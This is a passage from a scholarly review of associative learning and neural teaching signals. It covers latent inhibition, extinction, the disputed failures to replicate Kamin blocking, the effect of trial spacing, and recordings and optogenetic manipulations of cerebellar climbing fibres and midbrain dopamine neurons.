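Miller, Barnet and Grahame (1995), in *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner Model*, reviewed the rule's successes and failures and traced the failures to its assumptions. Many of the failures come from the assumption that a single number can represent everything an animal knows about a cue. This implies that an animal should respond in the same way to two cues with the same number, whatever their history.

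Latent inhibition is a clear counterexample to the rule. Robert Lubow and Ulric Moore found in 1959 that sheep and goats learn more slowly about a cue that has already appeared on its own. The rule gives a familiar cue and a new one the same starting value of zero, so it predicts that animals will learn about both equally fast.

Extinction has the same problem. When the shock stops coming, the rule lowers the cue's strength until it reaches zero, and the cue should then be as good as new. But the old response can return in several ways:

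- after a few days' rest (spontaneous recovery);
- when the animal leaves the place where extinction happened (renewal);
- after some shocks without the cue (reinstatement).

Animals also often relearn an extinguished response in fewer trials than they first needed. Bach Lab rates the main forms of renewal "universal" and gives spontaneous recovery an A. It gives reinstatement and rapid relearning a B because some procedures fail to produce them. The rule can account for some renewal by treating the place of extinction as a safety signal, but it can't explain spontaneous recovery, because nothing in it changes between trials. Extinction apparently leaves much of the original learning intact and adds new learning that depends on time and place.

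Safety signals are also difficult to explain by prediction-error learning. If an animal expects −1 from such a signal and nothing happens, the error is +1, so repeatedly presenting the signal by itself should gradually weaken its effect. It did not in several experiments with rats and people, though Bach Lab grades this evidence only C.

A single number also does not represent which outcome the animal expects. If a food loses its appeal after training, for instance because it has made the animal ill, the animal's response to the cue for that food changes even if the cue and the food are never paired again. Bach Lab considers this effect universal.

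### Fifteen failures to find blocking

Blocking became the standard test for theories of learning, so it was awkward when a group with previous successes could not obtain it. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reported 15 experiments, nearly all the animal work on blocking that the senior author, Tom Beckers, had run or supervised since 2004. The experiments used fear and food conditioning in mice and rats, at laboratories in Leuven and Los Angeles. One group of animals first learned that cue A predicted an outcome, while the other learned this about cue B. Both groups then received A together with a new cue, X, followed by the same outcome. Blocking should have made the first group respond less to X than the second.

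None of the experiments found a significant difference. For the last one, the researchers registered their plan in advance and copied a published study as closely as they could, with 60 rats and a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect of the published size. They later confirmed that the rats could learn about X when it alone was paired with food. Pooled over all 15 experiments, the data were about eight times as likely if there was no blocking as if there was. Maes and colleagues did not deny that blocking exists, but argued that it depends on poorly understood conditions and that a bias towards publishing positive results may have made it look more reliable than it is.

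In *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, Soto replied that most of these results were to be expected. In ten of the experiments, A and X were stimuli of the same sense, usually two sounds. Several newer theories assume that animals tend to hear two similar sounds as a new whole. If so, what they know about A carries over only partly to the combination, so the outcome is again somewhat unexpected and X gains strength. In three other experiments, the control animals barely responded to X, which left little room for the blocked group to respond less. That leaves two experiments, which both used a light to block a tone in mice.

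*The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* (Sanderson, Jones and Austen, 2016) may explain those two. In mice, a light blocked a sound after 200 trials with the light but not after 80, although the animals' responses had levelled off by then. A sound blocked a light after either amount of training. An animal can evidently go on learning after its behaviour has stopped changing, so an experimenter who waits for the response to level off may still start the second phase too early.

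In *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, Maes, Krypotos and colleagues were not persuaded by Soto's argument. Other laboratories had often found blocking with two sounds, and the theories Soto cited predict no blocking only if animals treat the combination as completely new. Where Maes's group had recorded responses during training with cues from one sense, they saw little sign of this. They also calculated that each of the ten disputed experiments had at least a 70% chance of detecting blocking. At 70%, the chance that all ten would miss a real effect is about six in a million. But the 70% comes from published effect sizes, and if journals mostly print large effects, each experiment's chance of detecting blocking was lower. The calculation is therefore stronger evidence that the published effect sizes are too large than that blocking does not occur.

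Seraganian (2022) continued the argument in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, objecting to the choice of cues, the repeated test trials and the reliance on a single kind of control group. Alcala et al. (2023), in *Further evidence for the role of temporal contiguity*, discuss a proposal by Gonzalo Urcelay that cues trained together can compete, help one another or do neither, with Maes's results in the middle of that range. Bach Lab still gives blocking an A and calls its limiting conditions well known, which seems generous given how much the two sides disagree about those conditions.

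The case for error-driven learning remains fairly strong despite the failures to obtain blocking. As Soto points out, it also rests on overexpectation and conditioned inhibition, which are harder to explain without some kind of error. The failures are more of a problem for experiments that use blocking as a tool. If researchers stimulate some neurons and animals then learn about a cue that should have been blocked, the result means little unless the unstimulated animals showed blocking.

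### The time between rewards

The error rule counts trials and takes no notice of the time between them. Psychologists have long known that spacing trials out helps, but Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that over a wide range the benefit is proportional to the spacing. They gave thirsty mice a quarter-second tone and, about a second later, a drop of sugar water. The mice had learned once they reliably licked before the drop arrived. The last column multiplies the gap by the number of trials:

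| Gap between trials | Trials needed to learn | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 1.5 hours |
| 1 minute | 94 | 1.6 hours |
| 5 minutes | 17 | 1.4 hours |
| 10 minutes | 9 | 1.5 hours |
| 1 hour | 4 | 3.6 hours |

When rewards came between half a minute and ten minutes apart, the mice needed about an hour and a half of training, regardless of how many rewards it contained. Removing nine in ten trials did not slow their learning. The pattern no longer held when rewards came an hour apart. The mice still learned in very few trials, but in more than the one or two predicted by strict proportionality. Mice learning to fear a tone that preceded a shock also needed a third as many trials when the shocks came three times as far apart.

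Mice with longer gaps also had fewer rewards a day, so they might have learned faster because they were thirstier or found each reward more novel. Burke and colleagues therefore gave another group only six trials a day with one-minute gaps. These mice learned as slowly as others with one-minute gaps, and staying in the apparatus for most of an hour after the last trial didn't speed up learning. Adding irrelevant tones to the ten-minute gaps didn't slow learning. Drops of chocolate milk slowed learning about the sugar water a little, but much less than extra sugar water would have.

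To separate the effect of the gap between tones from that of the gap between rewards, the researchers kept the tones a minute apart and rewarded only half of them. The mice that learned needed 45 rewards instead of 94. An older theory that ties learning to the ratio between the gap and the delay from cue to reward predicts no change in that number. But two of the ten mice never learned to lick for the tone, and the rest ended up licking less than half as often as mice rewarded on every trial.

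These results count against any rule in which each pairing moves the learner's prediction a fixed fraction of the way towards the outcome. Under such a rule, nine pairings should produce the same amount of learning whether they are one minute apart or ten. Burke and colleagues fit the data better by making the fraction grow with the interval in temporal-difference learning, but nothing in the theory explains why it should grow.

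The researchers see the findings as a challenge to trial-based theories of learning in general, which may be too broad. A learning rule can compute the error correctly but use the wrong step size. Their main experiments had only one cue for the sugar water, so they did not test whether cues compete. They also measured licking and freezing rather than the conditioned blink, which mice can learn from trials only 10 to 15 seconds apart.

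### Attention as an alternative

Prediction error could instead change how much attention an animal pays to each cue, which would alter the context signals but not the teaching signal. Mackintosh's theory works this way, with animals attending most to the best predictors. Pearce and Hall (1980) proposed nearly the opposite, that animals attend to a cue while its consequences are still surprising and stop once they become predictable.

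Both theories explain latent inhibition better than the error rule does, because in both an animal stops attending to a light that is never followed by anything. They also fit Kamin's finding that rats learned a little about the light on the first trial when it was added to the noise, and nothing detectable on the next seven. In attention theories, this happens because an animal has to experience the outcome before it can learn that the new cue is redundant. The error rule can also explain the result if the unfamiliar light disturbed the rats' expectation enough to make the shock on that first trial slightly surprising.

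Kamin had weakened blocking by adding an unexpected second shock a few seconds after the first. In 1976, Anthony Dickinson, Geoffrey Hall and Mackintosh reported that leaving out an *expected* second shock weakens it too, which is harder for the error rule to explain. Under that rule, less shock than expected should reduce fear of the new cue, but the rats feared it more. Surprise of either kind seems to have kept their attention on the cue.

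The two attention theories are hard to reconcile. People learn new things faster about cues that have been reliable, as Mackintosh's theory predicts, but rats in some experiments learn faster about cues that have been unreliable, as Pearce and Hall's theory predicts. Bach Lab gives each finding a B and considers the boundary between them unclear. Attention also doesn't explain every case of blocking. When experimenters blocked a light in rabbits' eyeblink conditioning and then trained it alone, the rabbits learned about it as fast as rabbits that had never seen it. They should have been slower if they had learned to ignore the light, so a smaller prediction error seems to be the better explanation, at least for the blink.

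### Looking back from the outcome

Other theories hold that animals learn about a blocked cue but fail to show it. According to Ralph Miller's comparator hypothesis, a rat stores the link between light and shock, but responds weakly at the test because it compares the light with the noise, which was the better predictor. *Analysis of Mutants Suggests Kamin Blocking in C. elegans* provides some support, attributing blocking in this tiny worm to a failure of recall rather than storage. *Blocking Is Not 'Pure' Cue Competition* reports that changing the context affects rats' responses to a blocked cue much as it does after extinction, which suggests that one memory interferes with another.

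If the rat only compares the cues at the test, then extinguishing its fear of the noise should bring out the hidden fear of the light. Kamin tried this, and the light stayed blocked. Miller's laboratory later succeeded with much more extensive extinction, so the question is still open.

The theory that Burke and colleagues favour is retrospective in a different sense. Each time a reward arrives, the animal updates its estimate of how often the cue has come before rewards. It then combines this estimate with the overall frequencies of cues and rewards to work out how often a reward follows the cue, which is more useful to know. For this calculation to work, all the estimates have to cover the same stretch of the past. If that stretch is an hour, a reward every minute gives 60 updates, each of which should count for about a sixtieth, while a reward every ten minutes gives six, each of which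 should count for about a sixth. Learning per reward therefore grows in proportion to the interval between rewards, as it did in the mice.

The same theory explains latent inhibition without appeal to attention. An animal that has heard a tone many times without reward starts with a high estimate of how common the tone is, so it takes more rewarded tones to outweigh that estimate. Among the models that Burke and colleagues compared, theirs best fitted the effect of spacing, but the comparison did not include blocking or overexpectation.

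Rats may even use something like reasoning. Maes and colleagues mention reports that blocking is weaker in rats that have first learned that two cues together are followed by no larger an outcome than either cue alone. For these rats, getting the usual shock after noise and light together is not evidence that the light is harmless.

Under the error rule, the teaching signal that changes the connections has to shrink as the outcome becomes expected. In a theory based on attention or recall, it could stay the same, and a simple signal that food or pain had arrived might be enough. Overexpectation and the rabbits' blocked learning about the light favour an error signal, but they can't show where in the brain the expected outcome is subtracted from the actual one.

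Behaviour tells us even less about whether the teacher is innate. *How common is a common error term* describes pigeons that learned that a red light meant food. The experimenters then trained the birds to expect the red light, without food, after a click or a lamp. When they added a white light to that cue, the birds were slow to learn about the white light. This is ordinary blocking, except that the teacher was a red light whose importance the birds had learned only a few sessions before.

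## Recordings from neurons that signal error

Recordings can sometimes show where the brain subtracts the expected outcome from the actual one. If a neuron's response to an air puff shrinks as the puff becomes predictable, expectation has reduced the signal at or before that neuron. Otherwise, any subtraction must happen later in the pathway. Most such recordings come from climbing fibres in the cerebellum and dopamine neurons in the midbrain, with a few from circuits that respond to pain.

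### A new load on a monkey's arm

Each Purkinje cell has a single climbing fibre, so an electrode beside the cell can record both the presumed teaching signal, as complex spikes, and the learner's output, as ordinary "simple" spikes.

In *Purkinje cell activity during motor learning*, Gilbert and Thach (1977) tested the theories of Marr and Albus by recording from Purkinje cells in monkeys. The monkeys had long practised holding a handle steady against forces that pushed it one way and then the other. When the experimenters changed one of these forces, the monkeys held the handle badly until they adapted. During that period, many cells produced more complex spikes and fewer simple spikes. Once the monkeys had mastered the new load, complex spikes fell back towards their usual rate, but simple spikes stayed low.

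The lasting drop in simple spikes fits Albus's theory, in which synapses weaken, but not Marr's. The experiment is weaker evidence that the complex spikes signalled error, because a new load also changes sensation in the arm and how its muscles work.

Later work on monkeys found errors mixed with other information. In *Cerebellar complex spikes encode both destinations and errors in arm movements* (Kitazawa et al., 1998), monkeys reached for a target that appeared at a random place on a screen, and each reach lasted about a fifth of a second. Complex spikes at the start of the reach carried information about where the hand would land, and those at the end carried information about how far it had missed.

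### Firing without a visible error

Climbing fibres fire about once a second even when nothing seems to have gone wrong. In an eyeblink experiment with an air puff every 10 to 15 seconds, a fibre produces ten or more background impulses for each one the puff causes. Granule cells fire about five times a second in resting mice, according to *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning*, so some parallel-fibre synapses will by chance be active just before a background impulse.

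Real errors may stand out from these coincidences by producing a larger signal. In experiments described in the same review, an unexpected sensory event let more calcium into a Purkinje cell's dendrites than a background impulse did, and the amount varied from trial to trial with the strength of the event. One possible reason is that a climbing fibre can fire a short burst instead of a single impulse.

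The best evidence that such differences matter for learning comes from monkeys following a moving target with their eyes. A complex spike on one trial tends to precede a well-timed drop in simple spikes on the next trial, along with a small change in the eye movement. Longer complex spikes precede larger changes. *Modulation of Complex-Spike Duration and Probability during Cerebellar Motor Learning* (Yang and Lisberger, 2017) extended this to several kinds of training and found that both the length and the probability of complex spikes varied with the amount learned. This evidence is limited because an electrode detects the spike near the cell body, whereas the synapses change on the dendrites, and the length of the spike is only a rough guide to how much calcium enters there.

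Timing across cells may also help. Neighbouring cells in the inferior olive are electrically connected and tend to fire together, so an air puff or a slip can activate a whole strip of Purkinje cells, called a microzone, at the same moment. But background impulses are correlated too, so synchrony can be only part of the answer. *Predictive and reactive reward signals conveyed by climbing fiber inputs* (Kostadinov, Beau and colleagues, 2019) used the correlations in background activity to work out which cells belonged to which microzone.

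The low firing rate also makes it hard to signal that an outcome was better than expected. A fibre that fires once a second will fire by chance in a given 120-millisecond window on about one trial in nine. If it falls completely silent in that window, the Purkinje cell therefore receives one fewer impulse on only about one trial in nine. Averaged over many trials or many cells, this is a usable signal, but one silence gives an individual cell almost no information.

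### The blink response moves to the light

Ohmae and Medina (2015), in *Climbing fibers encode a temporal-difference prediction error during cerebellar learning in mice*, recorded from the part of the cerebellum that controls the eyelid. They trained seven mice over 10 to 15 daily sessions with a tone or a light 220 milliseconds before an air puff. Then they mixed these ordinary trials with unannounced puffs and with trials that had the cue without the puff.

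In 34 Purkinje cells, an unannounced puff reliably caused complex spikes. The same puff caused fewer when the mouse had already made a large learned blink. When no puff came, complex spikes fell slightly below their resting rate if the mouse had blinked, and stayed close to that rate if it hadn't.

That last result suggests that the expectation probably comes from the predictor's own output. The light came on in every trial without a puff, yet the olive quietened only when the mouse acted in anticipation of one. This fits the idea that the inhibitory pathway from the cerebellar nuclei to the olive subtracts the predictor's output on each trial from the signal for the puff.

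*Prediction signals in the cerebellum* draws a different conclusion from the same recordings. It finds more complex spikes after an unannounced puff than after an announced one that the mouse failed to blink at. The lid was open in both cases, so the eye received the same puff, and a signal that reflected only the outcome should have been the same. But Ohmae and Medina put both cases in the group with high activity, and attribute the reduction on other trials to inhibition that comes with the blink. The dip on trials without a puff is clearer evidence of subtraction, because there is no puff for the lid to block.

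In untrained mice, most fibres that responded to the puff did not respond to the light. In trained mice, such fibres responded about equally to both. The temporal-difference rule predicts this shift to the earliest reliable cue, although Ohmae and Medina could not follow any one fibre through the weeks of training and so did not observe the shift directly.

Ohmae and Medina also checked whether the complex spike at the light was just a by-product of the eyelid's movement. The spike was almost as common on trials without a blink, and it came equally soon whether the lid began to close early or late. In one mouse trained with a longer gap of 370 milliseconds, the blink came later but the spike did not. In *Delayed Complex Spike Response Evoked by Conditioned Stimulus Encodes Movement Onset Time*, Yarden-Rabinowitz and Yarom (2019) nevertheless link this spike, which comes about 80 milliseconds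 after the light, to the start of the movement, and explain its delay by the electrical properties of olive cells. Ohmae and Medina's checks are evidence against a close link with movement, but they do not settle whether the olive sets the delay.

Some climbing fibres responded to a new light or tone even in untrained mice, but the response faded within several sessions if no puff followed. A fibre that fires at a light may therefore be responding to novelty or to a learned prediction, and an experimenter has to know the animal's history to tell which.

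### Climbing fibres and reward

Air puffs fit the theory that climbing fibres signal mistakes, because nearly every puff that hits the eye is also a failure to blink in time, so water rewards are a harder test of the theory. Heffley, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Coordinated cerebellar climbing fiber activity signals learned sensorimotor predictions*, trained mice to press a lever and release it when a visual cue appeared. Climbing fibres fired most at correct releases, which predicted water, whereas a movement-error signal should have been strongest when a mouse released the lever at the wrong time.

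Kostadinov and colleagues gave mice a steering wheel that moved an object on a screen. The object appeared about 45 degrees to the left, and the mouse had to bring it within 15 degrees of the centre in a single turn. The mouse received water half a second after a successful turn. The researchers measured calcium in the dendrites of 1,101 Purkinje cells in six mice. Of the 32 microzones they identified, half became more active when the reward arrived and half became less active.

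They also gave some drops at random and others half a second after a tone, to vary how predictable the water was. In trained mice, responses were largest to random drops, smaller to drops earned with the wheel, and very small to drops after the tone. On the first day of training, the first three drops after the tone had the same effect as random drops, so the difference was learned.

On a tenth of successful trials, they then played the click of the water valve but gave no water. For the first tenth of a second, the Purkinje cells responded as they did to a real reward. Over the next tenth of a second, activity rose strongly in both types of microzone. Heffley and colleagues also saw a rise when an expected reward didn't come.

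In the blink experiment, a missing outcome lowered activity, so the change had the same sign as the error. In the reward tasks, an unexpected drop of water and the absence of an expected one could both raise activity. Such a signal marks surprise but not whether the outcome was better or worse than expected. If it always weakened the active synapses, both errors would change them in the same direction. The signal may still be useful if different microzones contribute to different movements, or if it destabilizes associations that no longer work. But the mice in Kostadinov's experiment also moved their mouths more, and less regularly, when the water was missing, so some of the activity could be related to searching for it.

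The animals in all these studies drank their rewards, and the cerebellum helps to control licking, so the recorded signals could reflect licking rather than reward. Filio, Otchere and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Cerebellar circuits anticipate dopamine rewards* by rewarding mice with dopamine inside the brain, which requires no licking or swallowing. Most climbing fibres still fired just after the reward.

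Reward responses are also widespread. In *Classical conditioning drives learned reward prediction signals in climbing fibers*, Heffley and Hull (2019) found them in three regions of the lateral cerebellum in mice that only had to wait for a cued reward. In *Cerebellar climbing fibers encode expected reward size*, Larry, Yarkoni and colleagues (2019) found that climbing fibres in monkeys fired more at a cue for a large reward, but that the size made no difference when the reward arrived. This would be expected of a prediction error, since the monkeys already knew the size by then.

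Other results fit less well with the idea that climbing fibres signal error. *Cerebellar climbing fibers signal flexible, rapidly adapting reward* (Vignali, Mutersbaugh and Hull, 2024) found that the fibres could develop the same response to a cue that never led to reward as to a similar cue that did, at least when both cues were perceived through the same sense. An accurate error signal should differ between the two cues once the mouse has learned the difference.

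Jin and Hull (2025), in *Reward-driven cerebellar climbing fiber activity influences both neural and behavioral learning*, tested how these responses arise and whether they matter. They first trained mice until the climbing fibres responded to a cue and no longer to the reward. The fibres then did not develop a response to a second cue that carried the same prediction. This resembles blocking, because no activity remained at the reward to train a response to the second cue.

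In a separate test, Jin and Hull used light to silence the inferior olive when unexpected rewards arrived during training. The response then transferred poorly to the cue, and the mice were worse at timing their licks before the water. So reward activity in these fibres contributes to learning. The deficit they describe is in lick timing, which suggests a narrower role than teaching an animal that water is coming or worth having.

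### Dopamine neurons and unexpected juice

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) connected recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons to the temporal-difference rule. In one task, a monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, they fired at the light and no longer at the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its resting rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

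No outside event triggered the pause, so the brain must have been keeping track of when the juice should come. Hollerman and Schultz (1998), in *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward*, confirmed that timing matters by showing that the neurons also responded to rewards that arrived at an unexpected moment.

Dopamine neurons responded with similar bursts to a small piece of apple and a drop of juice, and 55 to 80% of them showed each type of response. A puff of air to the hand or salty water in the mouth did not produce the burst. The signal therefore seems to carry one number to many places at once, as reinforcement learning requires. New and striking stimuli also activated the neurons for a few presentations, much as they activate climbing fibres.

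In these recordings, though, the juice became expected because the light had preceded it many times, so the responses might have depended on the number of pairings instead of on errors. *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory* (Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz, 2001) separated these possibilities with Kamin's blocking design. Monkeys learned that picture A led to juice and picture B did not. The experimenters then showed picture X with A and picture Y with B, and gave juice after both pairs. X and Y were paired with juice equally often, but the juice was a surprise only after B and Y.

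The monkeys learned accordingly. When each picture appeared alone, they licked for a median of 323 milliseconds after Y and not at all after X, even though eye tracking showed that they looked at both. Of the 85 dopamine neurons tested:

| Response when each picture appeared alone | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Y only | 39 |
| Both X and Y | 16 |
| X only | 0 |
| Neither | 30 |

The neurons' activity during training matched this outcome. Early on, juice after B and Y activated 19 of 38 neurons, and juice after A and X activated only 9. At the final test, where neither picture led to juice, 30 of the 85 neurons fired less when no juice came after Y, and only one did when none came after X.

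This is much stronger evidence than showing that dopamine follows reward, because it compares two cues with the same history of reward. However, 13 of the 16 neurons that responded to X had also responded to B before B was ever paired with juice. They probably responded to B because it resembled a rewarded picture, so a brief burst at a cue does not prove that the animal expects anything good from it.

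### The dispute over what dopamine signals

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, challenged the prediction-error account itself. They proposed that animals learn by looking back from each reward, as in the theory Burke and colleagues favour. In this theory, dopamine marks an event whose causes are worth learning.

The two theories make the same predictions about the classic experiments, so Jeong and colleagues looked for cases where their predictions differ. In one experiment, mice that had never tasted sugar water received drops of it at random times. If dopamine signals prediction error, the response should start high and perhaps fall a little as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum, grew with experience. A defender of prediction error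 can answer that a mouse first has to learn that the feel or sound of a drop means sugar, so early drops are less rewarding than they seem.

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian and colleagues (2025) replied with an experiment in which mice learned that a cue predicted a reward and then began to receive extra rewards. When the extra rewards came without a cue, the mice licked less and released less dopamine in response to the original cue. When a different cue preceded the extra rewards, neither response changed.

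The retrospective theory seems to predict a decline in both cases, because both add rewards that the original cue did not precede. Under the temporal-difference rule, unannounced rewards make the waiting time between trials more valuable, so the cue adds less value. Announced rewards leave the value of most of the waiting time unchanged. But this explanation works only if the model represents the waiting time suitably, and the researchers had to choose that representation.

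*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends the retrospective theory by arguing that mice may treat two cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable. When every reward follows some cue, the general link between cues and rewards survives and protects the original association. Both theories can now explain the result with one added assumption each, so we can no longer use the experiment to choose between them.

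Burke and colleagues have since found that the dopamine response to a cue, like the licking, develops at a rate proportional to the time between rewards. A temporal-difference learner whose step grows with that interval could produce both.

In both theories, dopamine depends on what the animal has already learned. Both also require a separate signal that something rewarding has happened. Recordings from dopamine neurons in trained animals show that signal only after the brain has combined it with learned estimates, so if a hardwired teaching signal for reward exists, it probably arises at least one step before the dopamine neurons.

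### Dopamine signals that are not about reward

Some dopamine signals appear to have little to do with value. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) taught rats that one neutral cue followed another before either was linked to food. Dopamine release in two parts of the striatum varied with errors in predicting the second cue, although that cue had no value to the rats at the time.

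Greenstreet and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, studied mice that had to choose an action according to a sound. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rear part, followed an action prediction error, the difference between the action the mouse took and how strongly that action was predicted. This error doesn't depend on reward. If a mouse has learned to turn left at a high tone half the time, turning left gives an error of 0.5. Once the habit reaches 90%, the same turn gives an error of only 0.1.

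A circuit that learns from this signal strengthens whatever the animal keeps doing. Greenstreet and colleagues found in models and experiments that the signal alone could not support learning guided by reward, such as learning to find food. It works well in combination with reward prediction error, with the reward system finding the right response and the action system turning it into a stable habit. The training signal comes from the animal's own behaviour, which is mostly learned, so a bad habit would train the circuit as well as a good one.

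### Shocks that the animal expects

A hardwired teaching signal for pain may run through the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that helps to organise freezing and other defences. In 2010 Joshua Johansen and colleagues reported recordings from this region and the amygdala while rats learned that a sound came before a shock. Neurons in both places responded strongly to unexpected shocks and less to shocks that the sound had led the rats to expect. When the researchers inactivated the periaqueductal grey with a drug, the amygdala responded less to shocks and the rats learned less fear.

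The expectation has therefore already had some effect by the time the signal reaches the midbrain, but it is less clear where the expectation acts. Fear can dull pain, partly through pathways from the periaqueductal grey to the spinal cord, so an expected shock may send a weaker signal into the brain. That would also be a form of subtraction, but it would happen close to the sense organs instead of in the circuit that learns.

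The periaqueductal grey also responds to what the animal has learned. In *Neural Correlates of Fear in the Periaqueductal Gray*, Watson, Cerminara and colleagues (2016) paired a sound with shock in rats and found that the sound then produced an electrical response there, at the stage when the rats froze most. Like the olive, this nucleus carries both innate and learned signals, and a recording from it doesn't separate them.

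### Errors, outcomes and mixtures

The main recordings compare as follows:

| Neurons and outcome | Unexpected outcome | Expected outcome | Missing outcome | Learned cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing fibres, air puff | More firing | Weaker response | Slightly less firing | More firing |
| Climbing fibres, water | More firing in most cells, less in some | Little response | More firing in many cells | More firing in many cells |
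| Dopamine neurons, juice | More firing | Little or no response | Less firing | More firing |

None of these is a pure outcome signal, since expectation changes all of them. Dopamine neurons in the juice experiments come closest to a pure error signal, apart from their response to novelty. The climbing fibres of the blink circuit seem to carry an outcome signal from the cornea minus a learned expectation, plus a learned response to the light. Climbing-fibre signals are even more mixed in reward tasks. *Predictive reward-prediction errors of climbing fiber inputs integrate modular reinforcement learning* builds on an analysis of mice that licked in response to sounds. That analysis split climbing-fibre activity into four components, for timing, error reduction, reward and the suppression of licking.

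Such labels partly reflect what the experimenters chose to measure. *Purkinje Cells in Crus I and II Encode the Visual Stimulus* (2026) describes monkeys that learned which hand to use for each of several new pictures. Their complex spikes became less frequent during learning, as expected of an error signal. But the paper interprets the decline as a sign that climbing fibres carry more than errors, because the spikes followed the pictures. The decline fits both interpretations, and it would also fit an explanation based on fading novelty.

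Even a clear error signal may not drive learning. *Gating of neural error signals during motor learning* (2014) compared two ways of training the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns, one that strengthened the reflex and one that weakened it. Both produced equally strong error signals in the same climbing fibres. The animals learned in both cases, but a climbing-fibre impulse on one trial predicted a change in the Purkinje cell's output on the next only when the reflex was growing stronger.

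## Experiments that stimulate or silence the teaching signal

Recordings can show that a signal comes before learning, but experimenters have to manipulate the signal to show that it causes learning. Producing the signal without the outcome that usually triggers it tests whether the signal is sufficient for learning, and blocking it when that outcome does occur tests whether it is necessary.

If stimulating the signal produces learning, the downstream circuits can learn from it, though another signal might teach them just as well. Finding that learning fails when the signal is silenced rules out another signal that could teach them alone, but the silenced signal may only keep the circuit working, without carrying any instruction. Timing helps to separate these cases. If learning depends on the signal arriving at a particular moment, and shifting the signal in time also shifts the learned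 response, the signal probably does more than keep the circuit working.

### Replacing the air puff

In 1986 Michael Mauk, Joseph Steinmetz and Richard Thompson trained rabbits by pairing a tone with an electric current in the inferior olive instead of an air puff. The current made the rabbits move, and after training the tone alone produced the same movement. Current in the tissue just above the olive could also cause movements, but the rabbits did not learn to make those in response to the tone, so the movement was probably not the teaching signal. The method's weakness is that an electrode excites whatever lies near its tip, including axons passing through.

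Silva and colleagues targeted specific cells by injecting a virus that put a light-sensitive protein into cells of the olive. They then replaced the puff with a 100-millisecond laser pulse, delivered either to the olive or to the ends of the climbing fibres in the cerebellum. In recordings, the laser caused complex spikes in Purkinje cells without significantly changing their rate of simple spikes. The pulse caused no blink in the seven mice that had the laser in the olive and the usual dose of virus, but it caused a very small twitch in four others that had received a fifth of that dose.

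Both groups learned to blink at the light over several days, and by the last session they did so about as often as mice trained with real puffs. They blinked only with the eye on the trained side, and the response faded once the light came without the laser. The researchers also lengthened the interval between the light and the laser from 300 to 500 milliseconds in four mice, and the learned blink shifted later to match. Two control mice without the protein received the same laser pulses and did not learn. That is a small control group, but the laser's light or heat alone would be unlikely to produce one-sided blinks at the right delay.

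The mice in one group learned to blink even though the training signal itself had never made them blink. An animal therefore does not have to practise the blink during training, or feel its own eyelid closing, to learn it.

### Purkinje cells as a possible second teacher

According to the main rival to the climbing-fibre theory, the Purkinje cell's simple spikes carry the teaching signal. An error usually causes a quick corrective movement as well as a burst in the climbing fibres, and simple spikes change along with the correction. That change could train the cerebellar nuclei downstream without input from the olive. This theory gained support when several groups found that exciting Purkinje cells directly with light could teach animals new limb and eye movements.

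Silva and colleagues found the same for the blink. Moderate laser light on Purkinje cells raised their simple spikes, and when the light went off, the spikes dipped below their normal rate and the mouse blinked. Four mice trained this way learned as well as mice trained with puffs. The stimulation had several effects at once, so the researchers varied them separately and looked at when the learned blink peaked:

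| Change to the laser on Purkinje cells | Mice per group | Effect on the evoked blink | Effect on the learned blink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts 400 instead of 200 ms after the light | 4 and 4 | Later | Later |
| Lasts 300 instead of 100 ms, same start | 4 and 2 | Later | No change |
| High instead of medium power, same start | 4 and 3 | Moves from the end of the pulse to its start | No change |

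High power also reversed the effect on simple spikes, which paused at the start of the pulse instead of increasing. The learned blink followed the start of the laser pulse, but it should have followed the evoked blink or the simple spikes if either had been the teaching signal.

The researchers suggest that the laser lets calcium into the Purkinje cell's dendrites, imitating the effect of a climbing fibre from inside the cell. They recorded events resembling complex spikes at the start of high-power pulses, which supports this. They saw no significant change in complex spikes at the lower powers that also produced learning, so the explanation is an inference for those pulses. When a laser stimulated the granule cells of six mice, the mice blinked but learned nothing. Their Purkinje cells' simple spikes changed, but the cells showed no events resembling complex spikes, which also supports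 the explanation.

Exciting Purkinje cells teaches the animal, but the artificial input probably entered the learning machinery one step after the natural teaching signal. A sufficiency result like this can mislead, because a researcher who had done only the first experiment might have concluded that Purkinje cells normally instruct the cerebellar nuclei through their simple spikes.

### Silencing the fibres

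To silence olive cells instead of stimulating them, Silva and colleagues gave mice Jaws, a protein that lets light silence a neuron. In these trials, the laser came on with a real air puff. Its duration varied randomly between 300 and 400 milliseconds because olive cells may fire in a burst when the silencing ends, and a burst at a fixed time could itself have become a teaching signal.

The laser stopped the puff from causing complex spikes, and the four mice did not learn. They still blinked normally at the puff, so they could feel it. Four other mice with the same protein but no laser learned as usual. A group with the laser but no protein would have helped exclude an effect of light or heat on the olive.

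The laser may also have done more than remove the teaching signal. It reduced the climbing fibres' background activity as well as their response to the puff, and a climbing fibre that fires below its resting rate may actively undo learning. The mice might therefore have failed to learn because the laser caused unlearning, even if a second teaching signal was still present.

Better evidence came from an accidental finding. Six of the mice that had learned so well from the laser failed to learn from a real puff with the laser off, although they blinked at the puff. The only manipulation left was the light-sensitive protein in their climbing fibres. Four mice given a fifth of the virus dose learned normally.

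Recordings showed what had gone wrong:

- The fibres' background rate was slightly lower than in ordinary mice, and 4 of the 15 Purkinje cells showed no spontaneous complex spikes at all.
- The puff was much less likely to cause a complex spike, and the spikes it did cause came late.
- Simple spikes looked normal.

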